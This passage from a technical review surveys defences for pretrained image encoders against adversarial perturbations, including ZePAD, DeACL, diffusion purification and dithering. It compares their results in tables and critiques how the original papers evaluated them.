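In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a similar attacker but harden each downstream model separately. They first tested several ordinary defences on traffic-sign recognition, and none was enough. Attacks made on the public encoder still changed more than half of the predictions after either adversarial training of the head alone or distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the old one. Pruning 60 per cent of the weights hardly weakened the attacks and lowered clean accuracy by nearly 30 points. Simple input filters also failed.

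Their own method, Gen-AF, has two stages. The first adversarially fine-tunes the encoder and the head together, with a learning rate 50 times smaller for the encoder than for the head so that the encoder keeps most of what it learned in pretraining. An extra loss term penalises any change that the attack causes in the distances between different images' features. The second stage perturbs the weights of one layer at a time to find which layers matter least for robustness, then retrains the least important 20 per cent of layers on clean images to recover accuracy.

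In one test, Zhou and colleagues started from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLR, a contrastive method, and used it to classify STL-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Their defence reached 68.7 per cent accuracy on clean images, compared with 62.8 per cent after ordinary training, and between 62.3 and 68.7 per cent under five attacks. TRADES, an older form of adversarial training, reached only about 51 per cent on both clean and attacked images.

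These attacks are much weaker than the ones that Pulfer and colleagues used. Each applies a single noise pattern to every image rather than computing a new one for each image. Fine-tuning also changes the weights that the attacker designed the pattern for. One model trained with TRADES scored 50.5 per cent on clean images and more than 52 per cent under each of the five attacks. Because these attacks raised its accuracy, we can learn very little from them about its robustness.

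### ZePAD, which combines three encoders

Gen-AF has to be repeated for every task. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) presents ZePAD, which is meant to require hardening only once and to preserve clean accuracy. The developer hardens two public encoders that were pretrained by different methods, and privately trains a third on clean images only. For each new task, the developer adds a small classification head to each encoder and leaves the encoders frozen.

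The hardening loss combines the classification error on attacked images with the same feature-distance term as in Gen-AF. Because of the classification error, this step, unlike Robustness Tokens, needs labels from one task. The feature-distance term seems to matter more. When Lei and colleagues raised its weight from 1 to 10, average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.5 to 79.9 per cent across five encoders, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

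ZePAD combines the three heads' answers according to their confidence. If mᵢ is the highest class probability from head i, that head's weight is

$$W_i=\frac{c_i}{c_1+c_2+c_3},\qquad c_i=m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)}.$$

The exponential increases the weight of confident heads. If one head gives its top class a probability of 0.9 and the other two give theirs 0.5, the first head receives 75 per cent of the total weight, compared with 47 per cent if weights were proportional to the probabilities.

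The reasoning is that a network is more confident on inputs that resemble its training data, so the clean encoder should dominate on clean images and the hardened encoders on attacked ones.

### ZePAD on new tasks

Lei and colleagues tested ZePAD with AdvEncoder, an attack that learns one noise pattern from the public encoder, under a budget of 10/255. The next table gives averages over eleven encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. The tasks are STL-10, ANIMALS10 (ten kinds of animal), GTSRB (German traffic signs), ImageNet20 (a small subset of ImageNet) and SVHN (house numbers). "Once" means the developer hardened the encoders on CIFAR-10, and "per task" means they did so on the task's own images.

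| Task | Clean, undefended | Clean, hardened once | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, hardened once | Attacked, hardened per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 82.6% | 84.9% | 52.0% | 73.2% | 73.1% |
| ANIMALS10 | 88.5% | 92.1% | 54.2% | 73.9% | 88.5% |
| GTSRB | 79.2% | 83.3% | 17.2% | 55.0% | 74.9% |
| ImageNet20 | 63.1% | 65.3% | 33.2% | 51.3% | 62.5% |
| SVHN | 66.4% | 77.1% | 13.1% | 59.5% | 87.0% |

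Hardening on CIFAR-10 helped on all five other datasets, but usually less than hardening on the task itself. The difference was 27.5 points on SVHN and practically zero on STL-10, probably because STL-10 has nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10, whereas SVHN consists of house numbers.

ZePAD's gains in clean accuracy are measured against an undefended system with one frozen encoder, while ZePAD has three encoders, including one that the developer trains from scratch. Where the undefended system was already strong, ZePAD sometimes reduced clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 96.2 to 92.4 per cent for one of the encoders. "Zero sacrifice" is therefore roughly true on average, but not for every encoder.

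Lei and colleagues found that running three encoders also took about 30 per cent more inference time and more than twice the memory. These increases are manageable for the small ResNet-18 networks they tested, but would be harder to accept for an encoder with a billion weights. By comparison, Robustness Tokens add only ten items to such an encoder's input sequence.

### How much comes from hardening

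Much of ZePAD's robustness comes from using encoders that the attacker did not target. In one test, Lei and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured accuracy on ANIMALS10:

| System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary encoder | 85.0% | 35.5% |
| Three encoders, none hardened | 90.8% | 59.4% |
| One hardened encoder and the clean one | 91.6% | 70.4% |
| Two hardened encoders, without the clean one | 84.5% | 72.5% |
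| Full ZePAD | 91.7% | 74.7% |

Adding two ordinary encoders raised robust accuracy by 24 points, about 60 per cent of the full system's gain. An attack on one encoder rarely works on another, so the two added encoders can often outvote the one under attack. Hardening added another 15 points.

The confidence rule itself contributes little. In a test on CIFAR-10 with five encoders, robust accuracy averaged 77.7 per cent with the rule and 75.8 per cent with a plain average of the three answers. The rule made almost no difference on clean images because the three heads were about equally confident.

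Lei and colleagues report a large advantage over Gen-AF. On STL-10 with the ImageNet-pretrained SimCLR encoder, ZePAD had a clean accuracy of 82.1 per cent and scored 73.3 per cent under AdvEncoder, against 68.7 and 62.3 per cent for Gen-AF. But ZePAD used three encoders and Gen-AF only one. The comparison also uses the version of ZePAD hardened on STL-10, so it does not test whether hardening once can replace hardening for each task. Nearly all the scores for the older methods match those published earlier by Zhou and colleagues.

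They also overstate how much Gen-AF lowers accuracy on clean images. Their introduction gives a drop from 81.99 to 68.69 per cent, but the first figure belongs to an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and the second to one pretrained on ImageNet. In the results from Zhou and colleagues, the ImageNet encoder improved from 62.81 to 68.69 per cent and the CIFAR-10 encoder from 81.99 to 82.14. Gen-AF did lower accuracy for some other encoders, including one pretrained with BYOL, another self-supervised method, which fell from 83.2 to 60.6 per cent on the same task.

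### Retrieval and segmentation

Lei and colleagues tested one task besides classification, retrieving similar house-number images from SVHN. Without a defence, the average score was 64.3 per cent on clean images and 57.8 per cent on attacked ones. With ZePAD, the scores were 86.8 and 78.0 per cent. ZePAD therefore improved retrieval but not its relative robustness, since the score under attack was about 90 per cent of the clean score with or without it. For one undefended encoder, the attack raised the score from 56.3 to 67.2 per cent, so this attack was a poor test of retrieval.

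They left out segmentation and object detection because these systems often have task-specific modules and skip connections that carry information from the encoder's early layers to the output. Replacing the encoder in such a system with a separate pretrained one would probably work badly. They plan to study segmentation models such as Segment Anything.

This is a fair reason for the networks they used, but it does not apply to every segmentation system. Pulfer and colleagues could test segmentation because a linear head on DINOv2's patch tokens needs no skip connections. ZePAD would still need changes for this task, because a single confidence value for the whole image can't be used to choose between encoders at each pixel. The evidence that ZePAD protects "diverse" tasks therefore comes almost entirely from classification.

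A further test with CLIP is similarly limited, because it doesn't show how well hardened CLIP resists attacks made on CLIP itself. ZePAD used hardened CLIP encoders to protect other, smaller encoders, and kept 80.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 92.1 per cent on STL-10 under attack. The undefended scores used for comparison come from attacks on the smaller encoders.

### An attacker who knows both public encoders

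Lei and colleagues also describe a white-box test in which the attacker knows both of the public encoders the developer started from, but not the hardened weights or the private clean encoder. This is still a public-copy attack, but with two public copies. ZePAD's robust accuracy was 80.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 89.1 per cent on SVHN, slightly higher than the 78.3 and 87.0 per cent in the main tests. The two tests used different pairs of encoders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But if the extra knowledge doesn't help the attacker at all, the attack probably doesn't use it well.

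Three of the same researchers have since developed a stronger attack. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods often fail because they apply one noise pattern to images that vary widely. They instead train a generator to make a different perturbation for each image, which moves the image's features towards those of a target image chosen by the attacker. Average accuracy on STL-10 fell to 14.9 per cent across ten undefended encoders, and 93.4 per cent of the attacked images received the target's class. Similar encoders still scored 52 per cent under AdvEncoder. The two experiments may not have used the same budget, but the difference suggests that ZePAD's main tests were fairly easy.

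ZePAD's clean encoder, which is not hardened, would also be an obvious target for an attacker who knows about the defence. Suppose that a perturbation makes this encoder's head assign a probability of 0.99 to the wrong class, while both hardened heads assign 0.6 to the right class. The confidence rule gives the clean encoder 73 per cent of the weight, and the system gives the wrong answer even though two of its three heads are right. The argument that attacked images lower the clean encoder's confidence holds only if the attacker has not optimised the perturbation to raise it.

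## Hardened encoders tested with attacks on each task

A hardened encoder is harder to defend when the attacker has its weights. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this case with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. They hardened the encoder once, without labels, and then attacked it through heads for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. The encoder resisted attacks on its features fairly well, but attacks through the task heads still succeeded almost every time.

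### Hardening without labels

Their hardening method, DeACL, comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*. It starts from a finished encoder f and trains a copy f_R to minimise

$$d\big(f_R(x),\,f(x)\big)\;+\;2\,d\big(f_R(x^{adv}),\,f_R(x)\big),$$

where x is a clean image, x^adv is an attacked version of it, and d is a distance based on cosine similarity, so it is small when two feature vectors point in nearly the same direction. The first term keeps the copy's clean features close to the original ones, so that they stay useful. The second term penalises any change that the attack causes in the copy's features. Zhang and colleagues also tried pulling the attacked features straight towards the original encoder's clean ones, as Schlarmann and colleagues do for CLIP, but found that this worked less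 well.

Earlier label-free methods learned the features and the robustness at the same time. DeACL separates the two steps, which reduced the computing needed on CIFAR-10 to 0.45 GPU-days, compared with between 2.65 and 12.6 for four earlier methods.

Kowalczuk and colleagues applied DeACL to a DINO ViT-B/16 encoder, with 100 passes through ImageNet and a training perturbation budget of 4/255. They also considered SimCLR and SimSiam, but their features were too poor for segmentation and depth estimation. They then froze the hardened encoder and trained a linear head for each of seven datasets.

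### One encoder under two kinds of attack

The test attacks had a budget of 8/255. The bracketed figures in the table are for the ordinary DINO encoder. Lower depth error is better.

| Dataset and measure | Clean images | Feature-space attack | Task-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 0.91 (0.94) | 0.73 (0.01) | 0.02 (0.00) |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 0.72 (0.76) | 0.55 (0.00) | 0.03 (0.00) |
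| STL-10, accuracy | 0.97 (0.98) | 0.83 (0.00) | 0.23 (0.00) |
| ADE20K, mIoU | 0.24 (0.27) | 0.14 (0.01) | 0.01 (0.01) |
| Cityscapes, mIoU | 0.36 (0.45) | 0.31 (0.06) | 0.03 (0.06) |
| PASCAL VOC, mIoU | 0.51 (0.56) | 0.30 (0.06) | 0.02 (0.00) |
| NYU Depth, error | 0.68 (0.61) | 0.92 (1.28) | 1.71 (1.79) |

On CIFAR-10, the hardened encoder was 73 per cent accurate under the feature-space attack but only 2 per cent accurate under the task-specific attack, below the 10 per cent expected from random guessing. In depth estimation, hardening removed about two-thirds of the extra error caused by the feature-space attack, but only about an eighth of that caused by the depth attack.

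The feature-space attack was a good substitute for a task-specific attack on the ordinary encoder. It was 99 per cent as effective on CIFAR-10 and fully as effective on Cityscapes, by the relative-efficiency formula that Pulfer and colleagues use. On the hardened encoder, these figures fell to 20 and 15 per cent. An evaluation that uses only feature-space attacks can therefore be informative about ordinary encoders but badly misleading about encoders trained to resist them.

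Kowalczuk and colleagues also tracked the scores during hardening. Resistance to the feature-space attack rose noticeably within about ten passes through the data and then levelled off. Resistance to the task-specific attacks hardly changed, except on STL-10, where it improved over the first 20 passes. Longer training with the same loss would probably not have closed the gap.

They state in their summary that hardening significantly lowers both clean and robust performance on tasks other than classification. The table supports the claim about clean performance, since clean mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 0.45 to 0.36. There is little support for a drop in robust performance, because scores under task-specific attacks were close to zero both before and after hardening, and scores under feature-space attacks improved on every dataset.

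### Why a small movement is enough

These results don't contradict the theorem that stable features protect every linear head. Hardening made the features move less, but evidently still far enough to cross the heads' class boundaries.

An example with two-dimensional features shows how the two attacks can give different results. Suppose a head predicts "cat" when the first coordinate is positive and "dog" when it is negative, and a clean picture of a cat has the features (1, 0), at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary.

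- On the ordinary encoder, the largest movement that an attacker can cause is (−2, 20), with a length of about 20. Most of it runs parallel to the boundary and does no harm, but the first coordinate still falls from 1 to −1, and the head answers "dog".
- Hardening shrinks this movement to (−0.4, 4). The first coordinate falls only to 0.6, so the answer is still "cat".
- A task-specific attacker on the hardened encoder looks for the largest drop in the first coordinate and finds the movement (−1.5, 0). It is less than half as long as the feature-space attacker's, but it takes the first coordinate to −0.5, and the head answers "dog".

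Hardening has reduced the largest movement by 80 per cent, and a feature-space attack no longer changes the head's prediction. The theorem would still give no guarantee, because the largest movement is about 4 and the boundary is 1 away.

In the example, a tenth of the feature-space attacker's movement happens to go in the harmful direction. A real encoder of this size has 768 feature dimensions, so a movement of length 4 in a random direction would typically have a component of about 4/√768, or 0.14, along any particular line. Real attacks do not move features in random directions, but a feature-space attack that doesn't use the head isn't aimed at the harmful direction. On an ordinary encoder this hardly matters, because the movement is so large that even a small fraction of it crosses the boundary.

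DeACL's loss also barely penalizes small movements. If an attack shifts a feature vector sideways by a tenth of its length, the cosine similarity is still 0.995, so a penalty of one minus the similarity would be only 0.005. Halving the shift would reduce that penalty to about 0.001. Shortening a few large movements would lower the loss much more, but a head whose decision boundary lies within a twentieth of the vector's length would be vulnerable to either shift.

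*Backbone is All You Need* found a similar pattern with ordinary encoders, where detectors of AI-generated images resisted attacks on the encoder's output features much better than they resisted attacks that went through a linear layer.

### Other possible reasons for the failure

DeACL had, however, worked against task-specific attacks in its original experiments. Zhang and colleagues hardened a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and trained a linear head on clean images. The system scored 80.2 per cent on clean images, 54.0 per cent under projected gradient descent on the classification loss, and 45.3 per cent under the stronger AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 the three scores were 52.8, 30.7 and 20.3 per cent. So a label-free loss on features can protect a task, at least when the encoder is hardened and tested on the same dataset.

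The two experiments differ in several ways, and any of these differences might account for part of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 8/255 for both training and testing, while Kowalczuk and colleagues trained at 4/255 and tested at 8/255. Their encoder was therefore tested with perturbations twice as large as any used in its training. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 3 points, whereas adversarial pretraining lowered it by 11 to 12 points in the experiments by Xing and colleagues, which is another sign that the hardening was light. The mismatch applied equally to the feature-space attack, so it can't by itself explain why the two attacks had such different effects. But Kowalczuk and colleagues did not publish results at 4/255, which might have shown some robustness on the tasks.

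*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) used the opposite arrangement, hardening a tokenizer without labels at 8/255 and attacking the tasks at 2/255. A tokenizer is a network that turns an image into a short sequence of codes. Robustness improved, even on datasets not used for hardening. A large training budget and a small test budget make success much more likely, so neither experiment alone shows whether label-free hardening works.

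Zhang and colleagues found that weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, was very important for DeACL. Reducing it from 0.0005 to 0.000001 lowered accuracy under the task-specific attack from 54.0 to 40.5 per cent. Kowalczuk and colleagues used no weight decay, which probably made their encoder less robust than it could have been, although the best setting for a transformer may be different. The effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiments is too small to explain a score of 2 per cent.

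DeACL as published computes each attacked image on the copy of the encoder being hardened. Five steps of projected gradient descent push the copy's features away from the original encoder's features for the clean image, and the attack is repeated as the copy changes. Kowalczuk and colleagues instead describe the attacked images as coming from the original encoder. If they trained this way, their copy learned to resist perturbations that work on the original, public encoder, and an attacker with the copy's own weights could look for new ones.

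The encoder's resistance to feature-space attacks is some evidence against this reading, provided that the researchers computed those attacks on the hardened copy. Their definition of the attack implies that they did, but they don't say so explicitly. If they used the original encoder, the attacks compared in the table above would differ in the attacker's knowledge as well as the attacker's aim, and the contrast would be much less surprising. Their code is public, so others can check both points.

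Kowalczuk and colleagues blame the low accuracy under attack on the difference between the images used for hardening and those used for testing. They hardened on ImageNet, and the task-specific attack left more than 3 per cent accuracy only on STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet. Accuracy was 23 per cent on STL-10 and 2 per cent on CIFAR-10. The two datasets have nearly the same ten classes, so the gap must come mostly from the images, which supports their explanation. The ImageNet encoder that Nern and colleagues tested also did badly on CIFAR-10.

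The mismatch is unlikely to be the whole reason, because accuracy on STL-10 still fell from 97 to 23 per cent. On CIFAR-10, where the match was poor, the encoder's features stayed stable enough under the feature-space attack to give 73 per cent accuracy. Stability under that attack therefore carried over to new images, but protection against task-specific attacks mostly did not.

Training may have made the encoder hard for the feature-space attack to search. If so, a task-specific attack could move the features further than the feature-space attack did, and the hardened features would be less stable than they seem. Measuring how far the task-specific attacks moved the features would reveal this, but Kowalczuk and colleagues report no such measurements. Targeting the class token for classification may also have weakened their feature-space attack.

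These explanations cannot be distinguished using only one hardened encoder. The geometric argument explains how the failure can happen, and the differences in training may be why it was so severe here.

Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest training on several kinds of attack at once, and possibly hardening the encoder for each intended task. That might well work, but the developer would have to know the tasks in advance, which would remove much of the appeal of hardening the encoder only once.

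### Robustness differences between ordinary encoders

Ordinary encoders also differ somewhat in how much accuracy they lose under attack. Çağatan and colleagues tested whether an encoder that does relatively well under attack on ImageNet also does well on other tasks. They compared seven self-supervised encoders, trained without labels, and one trained with labels. All eight were ResNet-50 networks with 23.5 million weights, trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs.

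The classification results are averages over 18 attacks that make a new perturbation for each image and 16 that apply one pattern to every image. There were seven attacks for segmentation and seven for detection, the task of drawing a box around each object and naming it. The encoders stayed frozen. The table gives the percentage of its clean score that each encoder lost.

| Encoder | ImageNet | Other classification datasets | Segmentation, PASCAL VOC | Detection, INRIA Person | Detection, COCO |
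|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 46 | 51 | 74 | 79 | 56 |
| BYOL | 48 | 55 | 75 | 80 | 55 |
| VICReg | 48 | 54 | 74 | 84 | 57 |
| Barlow Twins | 49 | 54 | 73 | 75 | 50 |
| SimCLR | 53 | 57 | 74 | 85 | 60 |
| DINO | 55 | 57 | 76 | 75 | 58 |
| Trained with labels | 55 | 60 | 78 | 79 | 67 |
| SwAV | 57 | 60 | 75 | 76 | 56 |

The ranking on ImageNet was almost the same on other classification datasets with linear heads. The rank correlation between the two sets of losses was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. A developer who plans to train linear classifiers could therefore use an encoder's ImageNet results as a guide.

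Segmentation and detection show no such clear relation. VICReg was among the best on ImageNet but among the worst at detecting people in the INRIA photographs, while DINO ranked sixth on ImageNet and first at detection.

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that robustness advantages on ImageNet largely disappear in these two tasks, but their data do not support so strong a conclusion. The rank correlation between the encoders' published scores on ImageNet and on the other datasets is about 0.5 for segmentation on PASCAL VOC, 0.5 for detection on COCO and −0.3 for detection on INRIA. With only eight encoders, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance, so they do not show whether a relation exists. The encoders also differed as much on COCO, where losses ranged from 50 to 67 per cent, as they did on ImageNet.

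### Strong attacks defeated every encoder

The averages don't show how much the attacks differed in strength. *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) gives a separate score for each attack. On PASCAL VOC, the two strongest attacks left every encoder with an mIoU below 1. The weakest, Asma, left them between 70 and 77, close to their clean scores. For Barlow Twins, Asma alone accounts for more than half of the average score under attack.

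The average loss will be similar for any encoder if some attacks wipe out nearly all of the score and others barely change it. The narrow range of losses on PASCAL VOC may therefore reflect the choice of attacks more than the encoders. A single attack can also create a difference between encoders that looks like a property of the encoders themselves. On Cityscapes, BYOL lost 84 per cent of its score while the others lost 74 to 77 per cent, and nearly all of that gap came from one attack, Asma.

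On ImageNet, too, the encoders differ clearly only under very weak attacks. Projected gradient descent left them with between 26 and 42 per cent accuracy at a budget of about 0.25/255, but at most 1.5 per cent at 1/255. None of them is robust by the standard of 8/255, so the experiment cannot show whether substantial robustness would carry over to segmentation or detection.

### Whether the rest of the network overrides the encoder

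Çağatan and colleagues suggest that attacks on segmentation and detection mainly exploit the task-specific layers, and they recommend defences designed for segmentation networks. If they are right about the attacks, hardening a shared encoder would do little for these tasks.

The attack reduced hardened DINO's mIoU on Cityscapes from 0.36 to 0.03 by moving the patch tokens slightly in a harmful direction. The model's segmentation head was a single linear layer, so the failure does not require elaborate task-specific layers.

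Li, Chen and Hu (2023) provide more direct evidence on detection in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*. They built detectors on a ResNet-50 encoder that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with labels. They attacked each complete detector with full knowledge of it, using 20 steps of projected gradient descent and a budget of 8/255. The table gives results for Faster R-CNN, a common detector, on PASCAL VOC. The score is average precision out of 100, where a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box (intersection over union) is at least half.

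| Encoder at the start | Adversarial training on the detection task | Clean score | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary, already trained on detection | Whole detector | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Hardened, then frozen | All parts except the encoder | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Hardened | Whole detector, with slower changes to the encoder | 69.7 | 32.2 |

The frozen, hardened encoder scored 10 points higher under attack than an ordinary encoder adversarially trained for detection, and it also scored higher on clean inputs. Freezing the encoder lowered the score under attack by only about 2 points compared with the best version. These results are evidence against the idea that the detector's own layers override the encoder.

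Li and colleagues then varied the detector and the encoder separately on COCO, with an attack budget of 4/255. Three very different detectors with the hardened ResNet-50 scored between 25.2 and 27.7 under attack. With a hardened ConvNeXt-T, which has a similar number of weights but was more robust on ImageNet, the same three scored between 31.7 and 32.4. The encoder mattered more than the detector. Attacks also transferred more easily between different detectors with the same type of encoder than between different encoders with the same detector. Much of the remaining weakness therefore seems to be in the encoder too.

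However, Li and colleagues adversarially trained the detection layers in every robust system. Their experiments therefore show that a hardened encoder helps a great deal, but not that it is enough on its own. An ordinary detector, trained on clean images, might score much lower with the same frozen encoder. The detection layers can still matter, even if they do not override the encoder.

The encoders that Çağatan and colleagues compared were all fragile, which may be why they found that the choice of encoder had so little effect. A difference should be easier to detect when the comparison includes a hardened encoder.

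### Newer encoders

Çağatan and colleagues also ran their classification attacks on the small and base versions of DINOv2, which lost 57 and 48 per cent of their ImageNet accuracy on average. Projected gradient descent with a budget of 1/255 reduced the accuracy of both to below 1 per cent. DINOv2's much larger training set therefore did not make it usefully robust to strong attacks.

No published audit appears to attack DINOv3 on several tasks in turn. *DINOv3* reports excellent results on ImageNet-C, a set of images with corruptions such as noise and blur, and good results on sketches and unusual photographs. These distortions are not optimised against the encoder, so the results give little indication of how it would fare against an attacker. *Dithering Defense* (2026), which covers six tasks, still uses the encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP.

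A useful audit of DINOv3 would need both feature-space attacks and attacks through the task heads. A feature-space attack might be enough to show a weakness in an ordinary encoder, but anyone who publishes a hardened version would also have to test it through the heads.

### How the results fit with Robustness Tokens

Pulfer and colleagues found that Robustness Tokens protected both classification and segmentation, but Kowalczuk and colleagues found that a loss with a very similar purpose gave tasks almost no protection. The results are roughly comparable because both groups tested segmentation on ADE20K with a pixel budget of 8/255. The most obvious difference is that the attackers in Pulfer and colleagues' tests did not know about the defence.

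| Encoder | Where the attacker computed the segmentation attack | Clean mIoU | mIoU under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B with Robustness Tokens | The public encoder, without the tokens | 45.0 | 23.4 |
| DINO hardened with DeACL | The hardened encoder | 24 | 1 |

The first system kept about half of its clean score and the second kept about 4 per cent. The attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole gap, because the encoders and the exact attacks differ, and Pulfer and colleagues also capped the total distortion of each image.

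Researchers could test how much of the gap between the published results for DeACL and Robustness Tokens comes from the attacker's access to the defended model. They could attack DINOv2 with its tokens in place, and they could compute task-specific attacks on ordinary DINO and try them on the hardened version. Attacks on ordinary CLIP almost never worked on hardened CLIP, so the hardened DINO would probably do far better in this second test than in the one it failed. If so, the two defenses would have much the same strength, and their published results would differ so much mainly because one group gave the attacker the defended model and the other did not.

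## Filtering the input to protect a frozen encoder

A developer who can't retrain an encoder f can still change the images that reach it. With a filter T in front, the heads receive f(T(x)) instead of f(x), so the filter and the encoder together act as one hardened encoder. If T gives the same output for a clean image and its attacked copy, every head's output stays the same too. Robustness Tokens also leave the encoder's weights unchanged, but they work inside a transformer, so they don't fit every encoder as a filter on the pixels does.

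*A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) gave an early demonstration that one filter can protect models for different tasks. The filter is a network trained to clean up images after a feature-space attack, without labels or any task's loss. It was placed in front of a classifier, a detector and a segmentation model. Under perturbations of up to 16/255, it raised the classifier's accuracy from 30.9 to 96.0 per cent, a detection score from 8.1 to 50.3 and a segmentation score from 7.3 to 47.3. On clean, unfiltered images, the detection score was 59.9 and the segmentation score was 56.8. The perturbations were computed on separate classifiers and were not designed to get past the filter.

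### Adding noise and removing it again

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, tested a filter called diffusion denoised smoothing on frozen DINOv2 encoders. It first adds Gaussian noise δ to the image x:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta),\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\tfrac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}I\right).$$

Raising the setting t lowers α_t, which adds more noise. A diffusion model, a network trained to recover images from noise, then estimates the clean image in one step. Strong noise should mask the perturbation, and the diffusion model fills in the lost detail with what photographs usually contain.

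The table shows results for the smallest DINOv2 with weak noise (t = 10) and strong noise (t = 396). The attacks had a budget of 3/255 and targeted each task's own loss, except in retrieval, where they moved the features. SIA optimises the perturbation over randomly resized, flipped, rotated or noisy versions of the image, so that the perturbation survives processing. A "filter-aware" attacker ran the noise and the denoiser at every step of the attack.

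| Filter | Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU | Depth error | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 94.9 | 79.3 | 0.55 | 84.5 |
| None | Projected gradient descent | 0.0 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| Weak noise | None | 95.5 | 79.0 | 0.58 | 83.8 |
| Weak noise | Projected gradient descent | 46.3 | 54.6 | 1.4 | 81.7 |
| Weak noise | SIA | 2.2 | 26.0 | 3.7 | 15.4 |
| Weak noise | Filter-aware gradient descent | 0.0 | 12.4 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
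| Strong noise | None | 80.6 | 61.3 | 0.79 | 62.0 |
| Strong noise | Projected gradient descent | 79.4 | 61.5 | 0.8 | 64.6 |
| Strong noise | Filter-aware gradient descent | 64.5 | 52.4 | 1.1 | 54.6 |

With weak noise, the filter barely reduced performance on clean images, but SIA defeated it without any knowledge of the filter, and the filter-aware attack left no protection. Strong noise reduced clean accuracy by 15 per cent, mIoU by 23 per cent and the retrieval score by 27 per cent, and raised the depth error by 44 per cent. In one picture, the denoiser removed a boat, and the segmentation map was empty. A larger encoder didn't help much, as the depth error on DINOv2-L rose by 57 per cent. Filtering can also harm language systems. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025) reports that DiffPure, a related diffusion filter, lowered accuracy on questions about clean ImageNet pictures from 81.5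 to 62.3 per cent.

The strong filter kept about two-thirds of the original, unfiltered score in classification, segmentation and retrieval against the filter-aware attack. This is far better than the DeACL encoder did against task-specific attacks, but the filter-aware attack had a much smaller perturbation budget (3/255 compared with 8/255).

The test may also overstate the protection, because the attackers drew fresh noise only once per step, and averaging over many draws gives a more reliable attack direction. With many draws and more steps, *ADBM* (2024) measured DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 45.8 per cent, where its inventors had reported 71.3. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that such filters remove perturbations poorly and resist attack mainly because their randomness keeps the attacker from finding the best direction.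 According to *TARO* (2026), both DiffPure and one-step denoising fell to 0.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 under an attack that uses smooth changes instead of pixel noise. That attack limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so it is a different test, but a real attacker could use it.

In these tests too, accuracy depended more on the direction in which the features moved than on how far they moved. Strong denoising of clean images reduced the average cosine similarity with the original class token to 0.60, but accuracy was 80.6 per cent. With weak noise and ordinary gradient descent, the similarity was higher, at 0.9, but accuracy was only 46.3 per cent.

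### Dithering

In May 2026 the same four researchers published *Dithering Defense*, which tests a filter that needs much less computation. The filter is Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old printing technique that imitates many shades with a few. It goes through the image row by row, rounds each colour value to the nearest of K allowed levels, and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels it hasn't reached yet.

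With K = 3, the allowed levels are 0, 127.5 and 255. A value of 60 becomes 0, and the missing 60 is spread over the neighbouring pixels. If an attacker has raised the value to 62, it still becomes 0, but the neighbours now receive 62. The extra 2 may push one of them over a rounding threshold, which changes where the dots fall. These changes erase the perturbation's fine pattern but hardly alter the average brightness of each small area. An optional Gaussian blur then merges the dots into smoother shades.

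Like dithering, plain rounding to three levels destroys fine patterns, but it leaves flat patches of the wrong colour. Rounding gave 85.9 per cent accuracy on clean images and 65.7 per cent under SIA, while dithering gave 91.7 and 75.2 per cent.

The experimenters used the smallest DINOv2 model for four tasks and PaliGemma for captioning and question answering. Every attack in the next table is SIA with a budget of 3/255, and none of the attackers took the filter into account.

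| Task and measure | No filter: clean | No filter: attacked | Dithering (K = 3) and blur: clean | Dithering and blur: attacked | Strong diffusion: clean | Strong diffusion: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 94.9 | 0.4 | 90.8 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 79.4 |
| Segmentation, mIoU | 79.3 | 21.3 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 61.3 | 61.5 |
| Depth, error | 0.55 | 4.11 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
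| Retrieval, average precision | 84.5 | 0.6 | 77.1 | 71.7 | 62.0 | 58.2 |
| Captioning, SPICE score | 24.9 | 5.8 | 18.7 | 16.6 | 15.2 | 15.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions, accuracy | 95.9 | 71.0 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| Questions about numbers, accuracy | 72.7 | 32.4 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 43.1 | 42.7 |
| Other questions, accuracy | 77.1 | 32.7 | 66.9 | 61.7 | 50.9 | 50.4 |

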